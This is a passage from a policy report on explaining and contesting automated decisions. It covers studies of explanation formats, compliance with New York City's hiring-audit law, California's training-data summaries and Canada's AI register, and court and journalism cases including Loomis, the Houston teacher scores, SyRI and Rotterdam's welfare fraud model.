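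The style of explanation may matter less outside the laboratory. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns and colleagues (2018) tested several styles on cases such as loans and insurance. Style mainly affected people's sense of justice when they could compare several styles, but a refused applicant normally sees only one.

A decision can also seem fair without being fair, and even an empty explanation can satisfy people. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues showed this in 1978 with requests to go first at a photocopier. "Because I have to make copies" explains nothing, but for small favours it worked about as well as a real reason. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) concludes that people notice when an explanation is missing but may be content with one that tells them nothing. Mishra and colleagues cite more recent evidence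 that placebic explanations can increase trust in software.

Langer's participants were harder to satisfy when the favour was larger, so someone refused a mortgage may read the lender's explanation more critically than a volunteer in an experiment reads one for an imaginary refusal. Even so, a regulator could not use customer satisfaction to judge the quality of a lender's explanations. An explanation that makes a wrong refusal feel fair could discourage a justified appeal.

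### Counterfactuals against lists of reasons

European judges have suggested counterfactual explanations, while American lenders send lists of principal reasons. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, compared the two formats by measuring what people achieved with them. In the main experiment, 100 participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been turned down for internships. They read a student's refusal letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming for acceptance in as few semesters as possible.

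The letter gave either a counterfactual, which showed one set of improved skills that would have been enough, or the three most important skills to improve, in order. The software that wrote the letters had no information about the timetable, and in half of the conditions the courses suggested by the counterfactual took three semesters although a two-semester route existed.

| | Counterfactual | List of reasons |
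|---|---|---|
| Successful reapplications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters, timetable suited the advice | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters, timetable did not suit it | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred the format | 74% | 26% |

Most people given a counterfactual followed it closely, even when this meant an extra semester for the student. People given a list of reasons more often weighed the requirements against the timetable. Loan applicants have similar constraints that a bank cannot see. A parent told to earn €3,000 more may be unable to work extra shifts but able to pay off a credit card, and a single counterfactual would not tell her whether paying it off would be enough.

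Later experiments in the series tried to improve both formats. Adding the size of each skill's contribution to the list had no significant benefit. Offering two counterfactuals instead of one led to more successful reapplications than the list, but students still took longer when the timetable did not suit the advice. A lender could reasonably send several counterfactuals with the main reasons, but Upadhyay and colleagues did not test that combination.

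The list also had an advantage because the model behind the refusals was a weighted sum, so improving an important skill always helped. In the bank example where a high income is worth little without savings, a ranked list could mislead the applicant, while a counterfactual would not.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to choosing a format for explanations. Three-quarters of these participants preferred counterfactuals, although counterfactuals did not help them more overall. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a study of predictions about business processes, people were most satisfied with rule-based explanations and least satisfied with counterfactuals. None of the formats significantly changed how confident they were in their decisions.

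Developers rarely compare counterfactual explanation methods by testing them on users. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 review that found only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods tested a method on users, and 7% compared different methods that way.

### From an explanation to an appeal

Reapplying for an internship is recourse rather than an appeal, and an appeal requires more than understanding the decision. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of people whose posts online platforms had removed. Of those who answered, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of the 245 said they did not know how to appeal or expected no reply. A better explanation of the removal would not have solved either problem, but clear instructions and a deadline for the platform's answer might have.

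The most encouraging evidence on appeals concerns people who help others appeal. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* studied social counsellors and found that explanations could help them identify grounds for contesting a decision and discuss it with their clients. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions, which are similar to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. They also wanted explanations to be short and considerate, because a refusal can upset a client. The findings describe how counsellors would use explanations but do not show how many appeals they won.

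None of these experiments gave people a wrong decision about their own lives and counted how many got it reversed. Most recruited paid participants online, and the money at stake was small. Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each correct review, plus a bonus of up to a dollar. A loan officer has more training and more to lose, but she has quotas and may grow used to a system that is usually right. The experiments therefore cannot show whether professionals would catch more or fewer errors than these participants.

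The experiments also gave people unusually good conditions for learning. Bansal's participants found out after every review whether they had been right, so they could learn when to distrust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should study this kind of learning more. A bank can give its staff this feedback only on approved loans, because nobody finds out which refused applicants would have repaid.

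A lender could run a more realistic test by sending refused applicants different kinds of letter at random, then recording who appeals and which refusals an independent reviewer overturns. The reviewer would also need to check a sample of refusals that nobody appealed, because a letter may lead to few appeals either by explaining good decisions well or by making bad ones sound convincing.

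## Measured compliance with disclosure laws

Explanations, audits, notices and descriptions of training data are no use to an applicant if organisations never release them. Once a disclosure law takes effect, researchers can count how many organisations publish what it requires, and read what they publish. Unlike the experiments, these counts concern real employers, AI companies and government departments. But they only measure what organisations disclose, and researchers need further evidence to connect those disclosures to anyone's rejected application.

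### What New York City requires of hiring tools

Three evaluations cover New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023 to software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants and candidates for promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

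An independent auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which may justify a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

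By contrast, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they have published anything, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

The New York audit is a form of system disclosure, but a rejected applicant can't learn from it why the tool rejected her or what data the tool was trained on. A tool can also have a good ratio without selecting qualified people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group could do the job. A tool that chose 50 men and 50 women at random would have a perfect ratio of 1, but on average it would reject 25 qualified men and 25 qualified women.

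### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and that only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit report.

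The count cannot establish that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its software "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, with one treating the score as the most important factor and the other giving it the same weight as other factors. Only the first would need an audit, and outsiders could not tell which employer that was.

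Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no document and cannot tell whether the law required one. They list seven possible reasons for a missing report or notice. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may be waiting for an auditor, may have kept a completed audit private, or may have put the documents where nobody can find them. It may also have sent the notice to candidates by email or post, as the law allows, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications.

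Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right. One company that used such tools elsewhere said it had avoided using them for New York City jobs in order to comply.

The sample is not typical of the city's employers either, because the researchers drew it mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates and from leading providers of internships. They also included employers whose audit reports they had found in a pilot search, which probably raised the share of employers with reports. The 5% figure is a rough measure of what a determined job seeker could find in the law's first months.

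Reports were hard to find even when they existed. Some employers put theirs in the website footer, others in a list of frequently asked questions or a downloadable file. Students often confused the reports with privacy notices, diversity statements and reports on pay. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool. Only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the tool used, so most would not have helped an applicant check whether the employer held wrong information about her.

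### Why an employer might hide a bad audit

The published audits looked favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Either nearly all the tools treated groups similarly, or employers with worse results kept them private.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. In a companion study, staff at auditing firms said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

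Employers have a financial reason not to publish. The penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't say whether each tool, each applicant or each job advertisement counts as a separate violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that publishing is riskier than breaking the law.

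A law could reduce this conflict by giving employers some credit for testing. Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect for hiring tools in October 2027, lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. But SB5 requires only notices to applicants and employees, not an audit. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, legislators dropped an earlier requirement to state the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, which would have given a rejected applicant something specific to dispute.

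### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports, which covered 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but the law covers only some of this software, so the difference between the two figures does not show how many companies violated it.

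At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This share is much higher than the nine low ratios among 386, partly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. If 2% of ratios are low and each audit reports 20 independent ratios, about a third of audits will contain at least one low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later collection of audits. All the low ratios they found involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

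The audits were often incomplete:

| Problem | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| No date on which the employer first used the tool | 86% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No job or position named | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |

The law requires disclosure of the date of first use, but not of the job. An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the law requires, but auditors evidently disagreed about which groups to include when finding that rate.

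Missing information about applicants can change the result completely. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much by supposing that all x applicants of unknown race or sex belonged to one group. If the tool selected s of the group's n known members, its true selection rate must then lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the earlier example, suppose 50 more applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected all 50, it selected 40 of 150 women, or 27%, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53. If it selected all 50, the rate for women rises to 60%, which is higher than the rate for men.

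Where audits gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which assumes that all applicants whose group was unknown belonged to the same one. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely. When they instead divided these applicants among groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share that could have been below 0.8 dropped to 28%. This is still an estimate of what was possible given the missing data, and the tools may have done better.

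The law also lets auditors leave out ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes statistical sense, since a ratio based on a few people is unreliable. But Wright and colleagues found that employers omitted 20% of ratios on this ground, mostly for Indigenous groups. An audit may therefore give no result for members of these groups.

Some audits did not measure the tool's effect on real applicants. The law allows "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of reports relied on it. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Neither is evidence of how the tool treats people. Audits with real data can also mislead, because several employers may pool their records. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came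 from the employer whose website they were reading.

For tools that score applicants, the audit compares how often each group scores above the median, but employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25. The bank in the loan example could hide the effect of its 10% cut-off in the same way.

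The people who commission and conduct these audits sometimes claim far more than they show. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, which used only test data, marked every result green on a dashboard.

### Whether the law has reduced discrimination

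Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or made it harder to observe. One problem is the lack of comparable figures over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the later audits used newer data, some mixed old and new data, and some appeared to reuse data from the same period. Few identified the version of the tool, so a better ratio could reflect an improved tool, a different tool or different applicants. Employers and auditors also tended to post each new audit at the old web address, erasing the previous one, so much of the record survives only because the researchers saved copies.

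An employer that withdraws a tool may go back to having people read CVs, and no law requires anyone to publish how biased those people are. The number of audits would fall, but the published documents would not show whether discrimination had risen or fallen.

The number of audits might not indicate the amount of harm. To measure harm, a researcher would need to know who applied, who was qualified, whom each employer rejected, and what would have happened without the tool. Even then, a citywide average would not show whether a particular applicant's rejection was wrong.

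### What the city's own inspectors missed

A regulator could solve the problem of null compliance by asking employers how they use their tools, but New York City mostly waited for complaints for the first two years. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a report in December 2025. The report called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

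City staff reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had not followed its own procedures for these reviews or consulted its technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law. The comparison covers only 32 companies and does not give a non-compliance rate for New York as a whole, but it suggests that an official finding of compliance was weak evidence that a company had complied.

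The city had received very few complaints, which is weak evidence that employers were complying with the law. A job seeker who receives no notice has no way of knowing that software screened her application. If she suspected it and called the city's 311 helpline, the call might not reach the right department. The helpline misrouted 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made about hiring tools.

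The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to fix how it routes complaints, train its staff, and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Interviews and demonstrations would help most, because they can reveal whether an employer relies on a tool that it says the law does not cover.

In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's paper still referred to "quiet enforcement activity", but warned employers not to assume this meant they were safe. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, says that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought a tougher approach from the Federal Trade Commission, and that the mayor has expanded the agency's budget and staff. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the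 agency's priorities and tells companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Some that do may find that they have needed an audit since 2023.

### What AI companies publish about training data

California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, shows the opposite pattern. OpenAI is publicly known to make generative AI, so it could hardly claim that the law does not cover it. Although Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published something, the content was weak.

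OpenAI posted a short document that lists broad sources: public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also said it takes steps to reduce personal information. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative services, from advertising to YouTube. It said its data sets may include copyrighted material and that some include personal information or aggregate consumer information. Anthropic gave the most detail, trying to address every item on the statute's list and describing some of its methods for acquiring and processing data.

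Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three companies' statements is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to help anyone press for better training practices, though all three companies would get full marks on a count of published documents. Google's statement, for example, says that the data "may include" copyrighted material, which is true of almost any large collection of text and doesn't tell an author whether Google used her book.

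The vagueness began in the legislature, where an early version of the bill required a description of the data. After industry objections, legislators changed this to a "high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a general range. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill because employers might use AI to hire and evaluate workers. Opponents said the bill did not distinguish between levels of risk, and some thought only high-risk AI should have to meet such standards. Legislators then limited the bill to generative AI. This excluded conventional software that scores job applicants, which was closer to the Federation's concern and to the high-risk AI those opponents had proposed covering.

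Enforcement is also uncertain because the statute names no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's unfair competition law, which sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. Private parties would have to show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose, which is harder than showing that they lost money because it used their work. A developer that admits to using someone's book may face a copyright claim worth far more than the penalty for not disclosing it. This gives developers an incentive to withhold information, just as New York employers have an incentive to hide a bad audit.

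xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court in California in 2025 to block AB 2013 rather than post a vague statement. It argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to give up trade secrets and the First by compelling it to speak. It says the disclosures would give competitors a "roadmap" to its methods. That is hard to believe given its rivals' statements, from which a competitor could learn almost nothing about how to train a model. But xAI could reply that the statute requires more than those companies have provided. xAI also argues that the law contains no explanation of how the information would be valuable to consumers. Shen and colleagues partly agree, because they find that the required disclosures do not match the law's aims.

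The EU's rules for public summaries of the data used to train general-purpose models avoid some of these weaknesses. The Commission issued a common template in July 2025, so readers can compare developers and see when one gives little detail in a section. The Commission can also fine providers that fail to comply. Shen and colleagues expect this to improve compliance, but think it is not yet clear whether the information will be useful enough to change how companies act.

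Outsiders can also compare developers without a legal template. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, introduced ten indicators about data, such as its size, its sources and whether it includes personal information. Shen and colleagues value these comparisons but object that the index does not specify what each disclosure should achieve. A company could raise its score by fully describing a poor data set.

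### Public registers of government systems

Governments can disclose their own use of AI by publishing a register of the systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to do so. Canada released a register of AI systems across its federal government in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono et al., 2026) analysed all 409 entries.

The entries came from 42 of more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the others may have no AI systems to report, but a reader cannot tell which, so the idea of null compliance applies here too. About 44% of the systems were still in development and 39% were in use. Outside vendors built 38% of the systems, and Microsoft alone accounted for 46.

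About 86% of the systems were for government employees to use, but these internal tools can still affect people outside government. The register includes software that highlights "essential details" for officials who review employers' applications to hire foreign workers, and software that scores the risk of packages arriving by courier.

The register has much more detail about what the software does than about how officials use it. The border agency's entry for Fuzzy Search describes a tool that helps flag high-risk travellers. The tool draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but the entry contains almost nothing about how officers check a match. If the tool wrongly matches a traveller to someone with a similar name, the traveller could learn from the register that the tool exists, but not whether an officer must investigate before acting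 on the flag.

Other entries do not describe the system's errors. An entry for software that verifies identity documents says that it works "when certain criteria are met", without explaining how it handles a blurred photograph or a forgery. Many entries do not mention uncertainty or limits. Few entries describe staff training, and 24% do not specify whether the system uses personal information.

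A register can also omit a whole system or list it under an unfamiliar name. Chinook, a tool that Canadian immigration officials use to process applications for visas and for study and work permits, has been widely criticized but does not appear under that name. Das and colleagues say it may be listed under another name, but an applicant who had read about Chinook in the news and searched for it would not find it.

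Canada's disclosure rules are more demanding. Since 2019, a government directive has required federal agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a separate project that tracked 303 automated government tools and found public assessments for only 4% of them. The directive may not have required assessments for all 303, so this is another low rate with an uncertain denominator.

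Das and colleagues examined only the text of the register entries, and a department may have careful review procedures that it did not describe. But an undescribed procedure is little help to someone trying to contest a decision. She would need to know which decisions the system influences, what data it takes from her file, who reviews its output and where to appeal. The register's standard fields cover the system's name, purpose, users, developer and data sources, which is only part of what she needs.

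A state audit examined New York City's reliance on its agencies to report which AI systems they use (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The record number may mean that agencies have become more open, that they use more AI, or both.

### When disclosure changes conduct

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies. As Shen and colleagues summarise their account, such laws work only if the information changes what its readers do and their response makes the disclosing organisation behave as lawmakers intended. For example, a restaurant that must display a poor hygiene grade has a reason to clean its kitchen if diners go elsewhere.

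People can seldom avoid a high-risk AI system by going elsewhere. Local Law 144 relies on job seekers to find the audits, understand them and avoid employers with biased tools, but someone who needs work may apply anyway. The law doesn't generally require employers to offer a human alternative, so her only way to opt out may be not to apply. Travellers cannot choose a different border agency, and benefit claimants cannot take their claims to another government.

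The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more sceptical of mandated disclosure in general, arguing that most people neither understand nor use the mass of information such laws produce. Shen and colleagues cite American home loans, where borrowers may face 50 different disclosure forms, yet these do not stop predatory lending. A summary of training data is at least as hard to interpret as a loan form, and it concerns a product the reader may never have chosen.

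This criticism is strongest where ordinary people are the only audience. Shen and colleagues think disclosure should instead be aimed at journalists, academics and non-profit organisations, who can make it useful to others. Gerchick and colleagues did this with the New York audits. They found that reports posted by several employers appeared to contain results from the same analysis, which no job seeker reading a single report could have noticed. They also published their data set so that others can continue the work. However, they spent hundreds of hours finding the reports because the city keeps no central collection.

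An organisation may also change its behaviour to avoid having to make a disclosure, as the employer that kept its hiring tools out of New York City did. A duty to publish may discourage careless uses of a tool, but it could equally discourage the use of a fair tool whose owner does not want the expense of an audit.

American nutrition labels, which many advocates of AI transparency take as their model, show what can happen without enforcement. Labels became widespread after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a standard format in 1973. In 1994 the agency tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which shares responsibility for food labels, later stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Shen and colleagues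 call the difference between what the law requires and what anyone checks the "enforcement gap".

Consumers cannot sue over false labels under federal law, but competitors can. In 2014 the Supreme Court let the juice company POM Wonderful sue Coca-Cola over how it advertised the pomegranate in a drink. An AI company might have the skill and motive to expose a rival's false account of its training data, but a bank has much less reason to investigate how another bank treats rejected applicants.

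Food companies can also satisfy a labelling rule without helping the people it was meant to protect. After the United States required sesame to be labelled as a major allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for reporting too much than too little. People with allergies then had fewer products to choose from. Google's statement that its data may include copyrighted material gives the company similar protection and requires almost nothing of it.

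A laboratory can check the vitamin figure on a food label, but Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can verify a statement such as "the data include copyrighted works" by testing the finished model alone. A regulator would need the data or the company's records, as well as staff who can interpret them, and agencies have few AI experts. Checking paperwork can also divert inspectors from more serious misconduct. A small agency's staff would learn more about who was losing jobs because of hiring tools by testing a few widely used ones on real applications than by spending a year confirming that hundreds of employers had posted an audit.

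## Case histories in which a system was opened to scrutiny

A few well-recorded cases show what happens when someone gains access to a system's workings or asks a court for help in doing so, which counts of published documents cannot show. The cases show what particular people learned and what they could do with it, but not how often such efforts succeed. All the decided cases concern governments, and most of the systems are simpler than the AI on sale in 2026.

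### Loomis: a secret score with warnings attached

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis objected that he could not check his score because its developer, Northpointe, kept the weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). He could have corrected a false answer or argued that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. But without what-if access, he could not have found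 out whether a correction would change his score.

The two sides also disagreed about whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men, and because its method was secret, neither could prove its version. The court approved the use of gender either way, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate.

The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry five warnings:

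- Northpointe keeps the method secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

These warnings are a form of system disclosure, but they mostly list what nobody in the courtroom knows. A judge who reads them still cannot tell whether the defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

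The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Any judge can say so, and a defendant has little hope of disproving it. The SCHUFA ruling similarly leaves room for banks to claim that they did not rely heavily on a credit score.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason.

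### Houston: scores that even the employer could not check

Houston's teachers also faced a secret score, and they did better. From 2011 the school district rated many of them with EVAAS, software from the company SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

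Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, but the two figures led to different ratings. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In 2013–14, 25% of those teachers left.

SAS withheld its code from both the teachers and the district, and the district did not audit the scores it received. The district also told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's ratings. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind every other teacher's score to verify her own.

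In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas had to decide whether the teachers' claims could go to trial. Judge Stephen Smith relied on an older case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had ruled the dismissals unfair because the controllers' urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested. Smith concluded that teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores.

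He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public body makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that rule out a fair hearing, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This avoids the usual argument about whether a company must give up its secrets, though the company may lose public customers who need to justify their decisions.

The parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge, according to the union statement reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017). The district also paid $237,000 in legal fees, according to *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (American School & University, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had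 no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, so the settlement mainly stopped it from resuming the practice.

The teachers' victory was also narrow. Smith rejected their claim that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He considered a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly from the right data. The ruling would not help a teacher who could reproduce her score exactly but believed that test results are a bad measure of teaching.

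Loomis and the Houston teachers both faced trade secret claims, but the courts disagreed on how much the scores mattered. Houston's policy made low scores grounds for losing a job, and Judge Smith did not believe a hearing officer could freely ignore them. In Wisconsin, the justices believed the sentencing judge, who said the score had made no difference.

### Asking for the model in court

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial. This process, called discovery, is potentially the most powerful way for a private person to see inside a company's model, but the Houston case shows two of its limits. When the teachers asked for the algorithm, the district replied that it did not have it. The teachers' expert got far more access to the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores.

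Patients' families have since sued a private insurer in federal court in Minnesota, in the 2023 case *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that UnitedHealth used a model called nH Predict to cut off payment for older patients' nursing care against their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and is not used to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, because UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make those decisions.

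For that claim, the model's weights matter less than how employees used its predictions. The plaintiffs need instructions, emails and records of how often staff departed from the model's output. Disclosure laws rarely cover such material, but discovery can. However, discovery requires a lawsuit strong enough to survive early dismissal, and courts often keep the material companies produce confidential.

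### SyRI: when opacity is itself unlawful

The Dutch government's SyRI system (Systeem Risico Indicatie) let public bodies combine their records to look for benefit and tax fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance. In a typical project, officials chose a neighbourhood and pooled its residents' records. A processing agency replaced names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. It then restored the names of those the model had flagged, and government analysts decided whom to report for possible investigation.

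The government kept its risk models confidential. It put risk reports in a register, but people learned they were in it only if they asked, which few would have had reason to do.

Several civil rights groups, a trade union and two individuals sued. The Hague District Court ruled in February 2020 that the legislation violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state should use new technology for it. But they found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the main provisions had no binding effect.

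The Wisconsin court let judges keep using a secret method as long as they read the warnings. The Dutch court found SyRI unlawful partly because there was no way to verify it. That court reviewed the legislation itself, so the claimants could win without proving that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone.

For the same reason, no resident could learn from the ruling whether an investigation of her had been justified. The ruling also did not apply to similar systems that ran under other rules. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, and several cities had already dropped SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. Rotterdam was one of them, but it kept using its own fraud model.

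### What journalists found inside Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by predicted risk of fraud. It investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model used 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, including age, number of children and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people at home, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes.

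Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the system. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the city first released the source code, the list of inputs and its own performance tests. After further negotiations, it handed over the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts summarising them instead. The journalists then found the training records, without names, in the computer code behind the charts. The city said that this "should not have happened".

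The source code contained a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The performance tests showed that the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud.

With the model file, the journalists could make two copies of everyone's records, give the same facts different values in each copy and compare the scores. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when everyone was listed as speaking poor Dutch as when everyone was listed as speaking good Dutch. It flagged more than five times as many when everyone was listed as a migrant mother as when everyone was listed as a single Dutch man.

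Only 52 of the 12,707 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age was by far the model's most important input, and being young raised a person's score.

The disclosed data lacked the column that recorded who had been found to have broken the rules. Without it, the journalists could show that the model scored some groups higher, but not whether its scores were wrong more often for those groups. They also could not rule out that young people really did break the rules more. Even this unusually complete disclosure omitted the information an applicant would most need to argue that the model's scores were wrong for people like her.

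Rotterdam paused the system in 2021, before the journalists published in March 2023. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) reports that the pause came after the city's Court of Audit warned of biased results and found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city says its own tests had also found bias it could not remove. A later Pulitzer Center article, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), credits the journalists with forcing the suspension, which the dates rule out. The official auditor's report achieved more than the journalists later did by examining the model itself, though the journalists informed the public. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) notes that informing the public took six years from the system's launch.

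### Two people who saw their scores

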